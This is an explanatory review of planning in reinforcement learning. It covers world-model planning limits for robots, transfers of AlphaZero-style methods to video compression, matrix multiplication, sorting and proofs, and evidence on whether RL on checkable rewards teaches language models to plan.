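A model can improve at prediction without becoming more useful for planning. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named this problem. Developers train the model to predict accurately, then use it to earn rewards that played no part in its training. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a survey of proposed solutions, reports that accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the actions chosen.

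The real world is far more complex than any agent's model of it, so every model has to leave something out. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a model with limited capacity, which may learn to predict the background of an image and neglect a small moving object because the background fills more of the picture. That lowers the model's average error, but a robot that has to catch a ball needs to predict where the ball will be.

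MuZero's value-equivalent model is one answer to this problem. Eysenbach and colleagues train the model and the policy together to maximize a single objective, a lower bound on the expected reward. Their agent performed about as well as earlier model-based agents, and better on some tasks where exploration is hard. But both methods need a reward during training.

### What games supply

Games run fast and restart automatically, whereas a robot has to practise in real time and someone has to put everything back after each attempt. The *Roadmap* adds that the most important events, such as rare faults, may never appear in the training data.

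One way round this is to practise in simulation while varying the friction, lighting and other conditions, so that the real world looks like one more variation. Another is to learn from recordings, as Dreamer 4 did, but recordings that include the actions are scarce. The internet has a vast amount of video, but very little of it records the commands or forces behind each movement.

A chess program also gets a complete list of legal moves. Planning is harder when nobody has listed the options, because a planner can't compare options that nobody has thought of. A manager whose supplier is late, for example, could wait, find another supplier, redesign the product or renegotiate with the customer. Continuous movements are not a serious obstacle, since Sampled MuZero worked well by considering only a few at a time.

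In chess and Go, the player sees everything that matters. A robot senses only its immediate surroundings, which events elsewhere can change. A memory of past observations, like Dreamer's, helps. Many games hide information too, so games and real-world tasks differ in degree here.

The rules of chess also stay the same, but in the real world machines wear out, materials deform as they heat up, and people change their behaviour in response to a robot's. An agent can keep adapting, as AdA did, but AdA was tested only on tasks from the same family as those it had trained on.

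Finally, games have a clear score, which a program can use to learn a value function that lets it stop searching after a few moves. Many robot planners, such as V-JEPA 2-AC, have no value function and instead rate each predicted result by its distance from an image of the goal.

### How far ahead a robot's model can plan

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested how far ahead this kind of planning works. For each of five pretrained image encoders, they trained a network to predict how the encoder's features change when a simulated robot arm acts. The main tests used 16 Meta-World tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. The planner normally predicted five steps of each candidate plan. It scored the plan by how close any predicted state came to the target.

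In the first test, the model didn't control the robot. At various points in an expert's demonstration, the team compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random alternatives, using a later moment in the same demonstration as the target. A model counted as reliable at a given distance from the target if, on average, no more than 10% of the random alternatives scored better than the expert's actions.

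The models were reliable only for targets up to 5 or 10 steps ahead, depending on the encoder, while the expert took 16 to 53 steps to complete the tasks. In 2,958 recordings of real robots, the reliable range was between zero and five recorded frames, though frames and steps are not directly comparable.

Several tests count against prediction error as the explanation for the limited range. A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but had the same range. Training the model to predict five steps in a row instead of one extended the range from 5 to 10 steps with one encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, but training on 20 steps extended it no further.

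The team then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts every result exactly, and replaced the distance between features with the true distance of the hand and objects from their target positions. The planner still simulated five steps at a time. It succeeded in 92% of attempts when its target was five steps ahead on the expert's route, but in only 41% when the target was 20 steps ahead. The learned model succeeded in 40% of attempts with the 20-step target, so perfect predictions made almost no difference there.

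The distance score caused the problem. Suppose a robot has to move a cup to the other side of a table, and reaching the cup takes eight steps. Every five-step plan leaves the cup where it started, so the plans' scores differ only by where the hand ends up. A plan that moves the hand straight to the cup's destination may score better than one that moves it toward the cup.

Even when the score doesn't favour the wrong plan, it may barely distinguish between plans. In one set of situations, the best random plan came 40% closer to the target than the average plan when the target was five steps ahead, but only 3% closer when it was 20 steps ahead. When the task was to close a drawer, about three quarters of the random plans scored better than the expert's with the target 20 steps ahead, but none did once the model predicted all 20 steps. The model's predictions were already good enough, but the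 planner had stopped before they became informative.

Alrasheed and colleagues then let the V-JEPA 2.1 model control the arm in all 16 tasks.

| Steps imagined | What the planner received | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | First camera image and an image of the goal | 23% |
| 5 | New camera images and an image of the goal | 30% |
| 30, with the same computation | New camera images and an image of the goal | 47% |
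| 30, with six times the computation | New camera images and an image of the goal | 52% |
| 5 | New camera images and subgoals five steps ahead | 76% |

Looking again after each step helped only slightly when the goal was beyond the reach of the rollout. Nearby subgoals helped far more, but they came from an expert who had already completed the same episode, so the result shows only that the model can follow a route someone else has found. Training still mattered, since an untrained model given such subgoals in an earlier comparison succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes.

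Prediction error may matter more when a planner looks further ahead. On eight tasks with targets 20 steps away, extending the rollout from 5 to 20 steps raised success from 17% to 37% with the learned model, and from 4% to 55% with the simulator. The two planners measured distance differently, so prediction error may not explain the whole gap. The experiments also covered only one simulated arm and used encoders that were not adapted to its tasks. Agents that learn a value function, such as MuZero, may have different limits.

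### Why distance is a misleading score

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, prove that a planner with exact predictions and a perfect short search can stay still forever if it scores plans by distance to the goal. In their example, the agent moves along the curve y = x², which is shaped like a valley, and the goal is at (2, 4), on the right-hand slope. An agent at (−1, 1), on the left-hand slope, has to go down before it can go up. Its squared distance from the goal is

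(−1 − 2)² + (1 − 4)² = 18

At the bottom of the valley, (0, 0), it would be 4 + 16 = 20. Each plan moves the agent only a short way along the curve, and every such move takes it farther from the goal, so the best-scoring plan is to do nothing. If the agent aims instead at a series of nearby points along the curve, it reaches the goal.

Better predictions can't fix this, and they don't guarantee a sensible measure of distance. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) proves that two models can both predict perfectly yet disagree about which of two goals is closer. For example, a map could record north–south positions in metres and east–west positions in centimetres. It could describe every movement exactly, but a door one metre to the east would appear 100 units away, while a door two metres to the north would appear only two.

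A planner needs a score that measures progress. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) replaces straight-line distance with a distance that follows a network of neighbouring states. Straight-line scoring performed worse even with four times as many candidate plans.

Sommer and Schilling instead trained a value function on recorded experience to estimate how many steps remained to the goal. They tested it in TwoRoom, where the agent has to go through a door to reach a goal that may be just behind the wall. For goals 100 steps away, the value function raised a standard planner's success rate from 13.3% to 73.0% with one world model, but lowered it slightly with another, from 52.0% to 49.3%. They then trained a network to improve plans using the same value function. It succeeded 99.3% of the time with the first model and 94.0% with the second, and simulated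 nine plans per decision instead of 9,000.

These results narrow the gap with games, because a robot can learn a useful value function from recordings without reward from the environment. But the recordings must cover the relevant routes, and the team trained a separate planning network for each combination of model and task.

### Finding nearer goals

Liu and colleagues keep the model unchanged and give the planner a nearer target. Their method searches past recordings for a stretch that began in a situation similar to the current one and ended near the goal. The planner then targets the state five steps into that stretch. Across four tasks, this raised the average success rate from 9.2% to 59.8%. Two rounds of search towards a nearby target worked better than 30 rounds towards the final goal.

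However, much of the success came from the recordings. When they included the actions, copying the actions from the closest match succeeded 83.0% of the time. Using the model to choose among eight recorded action sequences raised this only to 83.8%. Planning helped more after the team had disturbed the starting position, raising the success rate from 65.6% with copying to 72.3% with the model's choice.

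Hierarchical planners generate their own subgoals. They first plan a few large steps, then work out the actions for each. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes one, HWM, that let a real robot arm pick up and place objects and use a drawer, given only an image of the goal. An ordinary planner failed at these tasks. But every method in the study became less successful as tasks got longer.

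*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2026) introduced a planner called ID-WM. Its high-level model generates states that the agent could reach within 25 steps, without specifying how. The planner links five of these into a route towards the goal, and a second model finds the actions. Overall, ID-WM did 135% better than planning with a single model. The table gives success rates for a harder version of the test, in which the agent saw only images and had to push a T-shaped block into position.

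| Distance to the goal | Single-level planner | HWM | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 84% | 96% | 90% |
| 50 steps | 16% | 46% | 60% |
| 75 steps | 0% | 14% | 50% |
| Random start and goal | 0% | 2% | 26% |

This is real progress on long tasks, but success still falls steeply with distance. ID-WM still scores its routes by their distance from the goal, but it copes better because its routes reach much further, which fits what Alrasheed and colleagues found. The *Roadmap* points out that a hierarchical planner can choose subgoals the agent cannot reach if nobody checks the large steps against real attempts.

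A more direct remedy for compounding errors is to predict several steps at once. A 35-step plan then needs seven predictions of five steps each. If each were right 98% of the time, all seven would be right 87% of the time, though predicting five steps is harder than predicting one. In *Beyond the Next Step*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that can predict different numbers of steps ahead. For goals 100 steps away, it raised the success rate from 36% to 68% in TwoRoom and from 42% to 50% at moving a cube, but only from 8% to 12% at pushing the T-shaped block.

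These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Du and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the jump lengths and reported the best one for each task and distance. But every attempt ended after 50 steps, which may have put some of the farthest goals out of reach. Longer jumps leave fewer chances for error, but the planner still judges the result by its distance from the goal.

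A third approach lets a trained policy suggest actions and uses a world model only to choose among them. Alrasheed and colleagues tried this with a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. At each step, the policy suggested eight action sequences, and the world model picked the one that came closest to a nearby subgoal. Success on the 16 main tasks rose from 65% to 77%, and the success rate didn't fall on any task. On the seven tasks with the most room for improvement, choosing with the learned world model gave 82% of the gain from choosing with a perfect simulator.

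Much as in AlphaZero, the policy narrows the options and the model checks them. The search can also stay small, since going beyond 16 suggestions brought no further benefit. But the subgoals again came from an expert, and the model can't help when all the policy's suggestions are bad. On four variants of familiar tasks, choosing among the policy's suggestions raised success from 25% to 49%. Searching with the world model alone, towards the same kind of subgoals, reached 99%. On four tasks with new objects or movements, the combination succeeded 6% of the time and the world model alone 10%, even with an expert's route to follow.

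## Where has planning with reinforcement learning worked outside games?

The training methods behind AlphaZero and MuZero have worked on several problems outside games, most impressively in mathematics and computer programming. In each case, engineers first turned the problem into something like a game, with legal moves, an automatic score and as many attempts as the hardware allowed. Physical robots have also learned to walk and move objects using Dreamer. However, the systems that steered balloons and controlled fusion plasma, two of the most famous real-world successes of reinforcement learning, didn't use a planner.

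### Compressing video

*MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) uses MuZero to pick the number from 0 to 255 that sets how coarsely a video encoder compresses each frame. A lower number gives a better picture but uses more data, and the whole video has to stay under a size limit. Planning ahead helps because data used on a quiet opening is no longer available for busier scenes later.

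The effect of one frame's setting on later frames is too complicated to write down, so the agent had to learn a model of the encoder. The original MuZero trains its model only on rewards, values and policies, but the team found it crucial to make this model predict other measurements of the encoding too.

Training also required a new kind of reward, because some videos are much harder to compress than others. The agent scored 1 for beating the running average of its own past results on the same video with the same size limit, and −1 for falling short. In this comparison, staying under the size limit took priority over picture quality.

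On 3,062 five-second clips, the best version used 6.28% less data than the encoder's standard method for the same quality, as measured by comparing pixels. The saving was only 1.88% according to VMAF, a measure of perceived quality. The agent went over the size limit in 16% of tests, compared with 64% for the standard method. In one clip, it saved data during the first 140 frames for a change of scene near the end. Its input included statistics about every frame from a first pass through the video, so it didn't have to guess that the change was coming.

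MuZero ran 200 simulations per decision during training but none in these tests, because encoding has to be quick. Instead, the agent took its policy network's most probable choice. Planning therefore helped by training the policy network, as it did in most of the tasks that Hamrick and colleagues studied. Mandhane and colleagues say the controller is ready for use in the encoder, but their results come from recorded clips, not a live service.

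### Finding faster algorithms

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a system built to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. Applying it twice handles 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

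AlphaTensor starts with a three-dimensional table of numbers that represents the problem. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the table and corresponds to one multiplication in the final algorithm. The game ends when every entry is zero, so every completed game gives a correct algorithm. AlphaTensor loses one point per move, which favors shorter games and therefore algorithms with fewer multiplications. There are usually more than 10^12 possible moves, so AlphaTensor samples a few of them to search, as Sampled MuZero does.

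AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in that setting. With ordinary numbers, it reduced the best known count for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one from 80 to 76. When rewarded for speed on a particular chip, it also found algorithms that ran faster there than Strassen's, though they did less well on other chips. Communications of the ACM nevertheless called the results "more theoretical than practical at this point".

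A plain copy of AlphaZero would have done much worse. The team designed a new network, had the agent play each problem in about 100,000 equivalent forms, and gave it five million artificial examples to imitate. These were easy to make because adding random patterns together produces a table with a known solution. One agent trained on many matrix sizes did better than agents trained on one size each, so some skill transferred between closely related problems.

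*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, which uses a similar approach to write very short programs. Each move adds one processor instruction. The state is the program so far and the contents of the computer's memory after running it on test inputs. The reward depends on whether the outputs are correct and on how short or fast the program is.

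AlphaDev found a program that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the best human program, and one that sorts five numbers in 42 instead of 46. For four numbers, it matched the human program's 28. One of the savings came from a step that finds the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C. An earlier step already ensures that B is no larger than C, so the program only needs to compare A and B.

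The maintainers of LLVM's standard C++ library, which millions of people use, adopted AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five items, the first changes to that part of the library in over a decade. The new routines made sorting up to 70% faster for lists of five items and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000.

It is less clear that the routines required planning. Mankowitz and colleagues also tried a random search that repeatedly altered a program and tended to keep the improvements. It failed to find the best programs when it started from nothing, but when it started from a good human program, it matched AlphaDev on all three of these sorts and used less computing. AlphaDev still did better on programs that handle lists of varying length, where a shorter program is not always faster. It also examined at most 12 million programs, compared with up to 31 trillion for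 the random search.

### How AlphaProof turns a proof into a game

AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's example of learning from experience, is the most ambitious of these systems. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain how it works. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. The game has these parts:

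- State: the facts available so far and the goals that remain to be proved.
- Move: a tactic, which is a line of Lean text that carries out a step such as simplifying an equation or splitting a goal in two.
- Result: Lean either rejects the tactic or returns the new state, so the search has a perfect model.
- Reward: −1 for each tactic, which favours short proofs.
- End: Lean accepts a complete proof, or the computing budget runs out.

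Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proving. If one part takes three more tactics and the other takes five, AlphaProof values the position at −5 rather than −8, counting only the longer part. This encourages it to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. AlphaProof then searches with nearly the same selection formula as AlphaZero, after converting the estimated number of remaining tactics, n, into a score:

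Q = γⁿ⁻¹

With γ = 0.9, for example, a goal that needs one more tactic scores 1, and a goal that needs five scores 0.66.

AlphaProof's search differs from AlphaZero's in several ways. There are too many possible lines of text to list, so AlphaProof samples tactics from its network and draws more of them at states the search visits often. It discards any that Lean rejects and merges those that lead to the same state. When a goal splits into parts, the search favours the part that looks hardest, because the proof fails if any part fails. AlphaProof has no opponent and Lean can restore any earlier state, so it can keep growing one tree until it finds a proof, whereas AlphaZero has to commit to a move and then search again from the new position.

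AlphaProof needed a huge supply of problems because mathematics, unlike chess, has no single starting position from which everything else can be reached. The team used a version of Gemini to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations were still useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. The network had first learned from code, mathematical text and about 300,000 steps of human proofs. It then learned from the proofs and disproofs it found in its own searches.

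This training took about 80,000 chip-days, and the translation took another 100,000. As the network improved, it needed less search. The final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 simulations, which earlier versions couldn't match even with far more.

### Training on variants of one problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can train on the problem before trying again. Gemini writes variants of it, such as simpler cases, generalisations, analogous problems and possible intermediate steps. For a statement about all whole numbers, a variant might cover only the even ones. Another program systematically changes the assumptions and goals. The most promising variants are used to generate more, for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands of problems.

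A copy of the trained network then repeats the usual cycle of search and learning on only the original problem and its variants. Each proof of an easier variant changes which tactics the network outputs and how it evaluates positions. The search may then find a proof of the original problem that it missed before.

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and on problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

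| Computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The first two rows are some of the best evidence outside games that planning at decision time helps, although the improvement of 10 or 11 percentage points took 360 times as much computing. Some of that improvement may come from extra attempts rather than better foresight, because Lean accepts any valid proof, including one that AlphaProof found by luck.

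At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. It solved neither of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated 500 candidate answers and AlphaProof ruled out many of the wrong ones. For each problem it solved, AlphaProof trained on variants of that problem for two to three days.

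General language models have since beaten that score, reaching gold-medal level at the olympiad (Yang, 2026, *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*). But AlphaProof still shows that AlphaZero's method can work where the possible moves are open-ended and proofs can be long.

### Robots that learn without a simulator

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained four real robots with Dreamer, using no simulator or human demonstrations. Unlike the mathematical systems, each robot had to learn its model from its own experience. As usual with Dreamer, the robots planned only in the background.

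A four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over within five minutes, stand about 20 minutes later, and walk after about an hour. When the researchers began pushing it with a pole, it took ten more minutes to learn to withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones. SAC, a model-free method, learned only to roll over in the time available.

Two robot arms learned to move objects between bins from camera images. One moved 2.5 objects a minute after eight hours, approaching the speed of people using a joystick. The model-free methods learned only to pick up an object and drop it back in the same bin. The other arm stood near a window, and its performance collapsed when the sun rose, then recovered after about five hours of more practice. On the fourth robot, a wheeled one that had to drive to a fixed spot, a model-free method did about as well as Dreamer.

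Wu and colleagues used the same settings for all four robots, which makes this an unusually clear example of the method transferring. But people still had to design each reward. The walking robot earned points first for being upright, then for holding its legs correctly, and only then for moving forward. The tasks were also short and repetitive, and mistakes did little harm beyond wear on the machine.

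*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* treats DayDreamer as an early example and cites later systems that use large datasets, including V-JEPA 2. Unlike DayDreamer, which had to train a policy for each task, the newer planners V-JEPA 2-AC and HWM can plan towards a goal shown in a picture. Even so, Yang wrote in February 2026 that robots could not yet do household chores reliably.

### Two successes without a planner

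Loon, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. A balloon could only rise or sink, so it steered by finding winds that blew the right way. Its task was to stay within 50 kilometres of a chosen point. It could measure the wind only where it was, had to rely on imperfect forecasts elsewhere, and needed to save battery power for the night. Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated that an exhaustive search would have to compare about 3^960 sequences of decisions.

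*Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido et al., 2020) describes the controller that solved this problem. It learned by model-free Q-learning from tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. In real flights, it made each decision with a single pass through a neural network. In a 39-day test over the Pacific, it kept balloons in range more often than the controller Loon's engineers had refined over many years, and it used less power. Loon adopted it for normal operations, but the company closed in 2021.

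The learned controller behaved as if it were planning, but its flight path alone doesn't show whether it was. In *The Balloon Learning Environment*, Greaves and Castro (2022) show a case where the older controller steered the balloon straight for the centre of the area and the wind pushed it out, while the learned one stayed in range longer by keeping to the edge. They describe this as planning ahead, but stored values could have produced the same choice, as they did at the fork.

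The other case is a controller for a tokamak, a machine that uses magnetic fields to hold the hot plasma needed for nuclear fusion. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained one network to command all of the machine's control coils. According to *Plasma Control*, a review of control methods, the network learned its policy from a simulator, and the engineers then compiled it to run in real time. The network held the plasma in several shapes and kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

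Fusion researchers have continued in this direction. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applies reinforcement learning to a different way that a plasma can fail. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to planning, because its method learns how the plasma behaves and works out how to shut it down safely.

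Lists of real-world successes often put controllers like these alongside MuZero. He and colleagues, for example, cite both video compression and plasma control as applications of deep reinforcement learning. Both do use it, but the argument from games is about planning. The balloon and tokamak controllers are good evidence that a policy trained in an imperfect simulation can control a real machine. They provide little evidence about whether an agent can plan in the real world, and the balloon results suggest that some long tasks don't require planning. Both controllers also had a simulator, a score and unlimited restarts during training, so they don't show what happens without those aids.

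If practising in a simulator counted as background planning because the simulator predicts the consequences of actions, every model-free agent trained on simulated Atari games would also count as a planner. These successes would then no longer be evidence for planning in particular.

### What the successes share

| Case | Simulator for training | Automatic score | Restarts | Possible actions | Planning at decision time |
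|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video compression | The encoder itself | Quality and file size | Unlimited | 256 per frame | No, only in training |
| AlphaTensor | Exact arithmetic | Number of multiplications, or speed | Unlimited | Usually over 10^12 | Yes |
| AlphaDev | Running the program | Correctness, and length or speed | Unlimited | The legal processor instructions | Yes |
| AlphaProof | Lean | A valid proof and its length | Unlimited | Any line of text | Yes |
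| DayDreamer | None | Calculated from sensors | Limited by the real robot | Motor settings or small movements | No, only in training |
| Balloons | Simulated winds | Staying in range | Unlimited in simulation | Up, down or stay | No |
| Tokamak | Simulated plasma | Match to a target plasma | Unlimited in simulation | Settings for every coil | No |

In these cases, planning worked outside games despite several apparent obstacles. AlphaTensor and AlphaProof handled far more possible moves than Go offers, MuZero learned to predict an encoder that nobody could describe with an equation, and DayDreamer learned without a simulator. However, a computer could calculate every agent's score, and repeated failure was acceptable in every case.

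The three systems that planned at decision time also had the advantage of needing to succeed only once, since a single good algorithm or proof is valuable even after many failed attempts. AlphaTensor therefore rates positions by how well they might turn out instead of by their average result. A robot or a hospital would need good results nearly every time, so rating options this way could be dangerous.

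Most of the transfers also required a lot of new design, such as the competition against past results in video compression and AlphaProof's 80 million translated problems. The transfers support the claim that AlphaZero's method can be adapted to very different domains, although people did much of the adapting.

Yang argues that the main remaining obstacle is the time and resources each attempt takes. Agents have surpassed people where attempts require little of either, but a single scientific experiment can take months. Yang proposes learning a world model from real data. Agents would do most of their practice in this model, with occasional real trials to test them and correct the model. DayDreamer did this on a small scale. In Yang's version, the model would also predict the reward, for example by having a second model judge videos of imagined attempts. Practice would then take much less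 time and fewer resources, but a planner could exploit errors in the predicted reward as well as in the model's other predictions. AlphaProof, by contrast, could rely on Lean to reject every invalid proof.

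## Does reinforcement learning teach language models to plan?

AlphaProof learned from proofs that a computer could check. Developers now train general language models with the same kind of checkable reward, usually without a tree search or a separate model of the world. Language models have become far better at planning problems with exact rules, and in one recent test the best of them beat the strongest specialised planning programs. It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from reinforcement learning. Controlled experiments suggest that this training mostly makes rare successes common, and that it builds new abilities only where the model already succeeds occasionally.

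### Training on checkable rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. The resulting base model already has broad knowledge of the world. Developers often then train it to imitate worked examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of reinforcement learning in which the model gets a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths question or a coding task with tests. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so nobody has to grade the reasoning.

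A popular method called GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for an attempt's advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from it:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the average reward in the group, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. (A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.)

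Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets it right once. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If two of the four were right, the advantages would be 1 and −1, so training reinforces a rare correct answer more strongly than a common one. If all four were wrong, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

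The training update applies to the whole answer, so it also reinforces any pointless detour the model took before reaching the right result.

Reinforcement learning on language models is model-free learning applied to a network that already contains broad knowledge, much like the system Ngo and colleagues had in mind. The model has no built-in search algorithm, so any planning has to happen in the text it writes or inside its network. If language models learn to plan this way, that supports the general idea that reward can produce planning, but it is little evidence about whether AlphaZero's method transfers to more complex domains.

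### Tests on formal planning problems

Planning researchers describe problems in a formal language called PDDL. A description lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. For each action, it states what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. In Blocksworld, for example, a hand moves one block at a time to build the required stacks. A program can check every step of a plan and reject one that sounds sensible but doesn't work.

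Language models used to be bad at planning. PlanBench, an early set of tests, includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and a second version that disguises the names of the actions and relations without changing the logic. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length, and found that it solved 37.3% of the problems when random names replaced the usual ones. Fast Downward, a classical planning program, solved them all in about a quarter of a second each. Shortly afterwards, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reported that o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of a disguised version, of which earlier language models had solved only a few percent.

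These problems are now much too easy. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models and classical planners on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The language models had no tools, and the planners had 30 minutes per problem. The best planner, Scorpion Maidu, had won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

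| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

This shows that language models can plan, at least for problems like these, contrary to the older view. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one had 1,729. The classical planners still needed far less compute, and they remain clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

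However, a long plan doesn't always need deep lookahead. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the stacks, a routine that works for any number of blocks. The language models did best in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, one such domain, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Sokoban, where one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

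Disguising the names only partly separates planning from recall. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised Sokoban and three other domains from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on familiar solutions. It never recognised the other four domains, and its total on those fell by only seven problems when the names were disguised. This is good evidence that it can work from rules it doesn't associate with a known puzzle.

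Many language models still plan worse when familiar terms are renamed. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld problems, which changed only the wording of the correct plans. The model's success rate fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40% with full renaming, as it produced more malformed and impossible actions. The size of the drop in one model doesn't reliably predict the drop in another. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, disguised names cut GPT-4.1's total by 100%, DeepSeek-R1's by 41% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by only 6%.

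Models can also do worse when they act step by step than when they write out a full plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks in ordinary language, ten of them impossible. The best set-up solved 78% of the possible tasks when it wrote out a complete plan. When models acted one step at a time, and an illegal action ended the attempt, none solved more than 40%. The agents could have worked out a full plan before acting, so the step-by-step setting need not have been harder, but they mostly acted without checking the current state. In both settings, the models recognised fewer than 10% of the impossible tasks. The models tested included cheap, older ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the percentages don't describe today's best systems.

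None of these tests isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 probably came from its training to solve problems that require reasoning. That is plausible, but researchers would have to compare the same model before and after this training to find out what it adds.

### New abilities or old ones?

Yue and colleagues made this comparison by giving each model many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. This measures reliability when k = 1, and how many of the problems the model can solve at all when k is large.

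Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its pass@256, the chance that it solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 1% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first problem on 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50% because it can no longer solve the second problem.

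Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because the team read a base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had answered correctly and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that current reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Training a model to copy solutions from a stronger one did extend that range.

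The finding matters less in practice than it may seem. A robot that would succeed once in 256 attempts is of little use if each failure breaks something, so greater reliability can make an unusable planner usable. It is also hard to define what is "already in the base model". A program that typed random characters would eventually produce any plan, and AlphaZero's first, random policy could in principle have played a perfect game. The important question is whether success is likely enough for training to find it.

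Other researchers were more optimistic. Cai and colleagues note that some concluded that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve. The disagreement was hard to resolve partly because nobody knew exactly what the base models had learned from the internet. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

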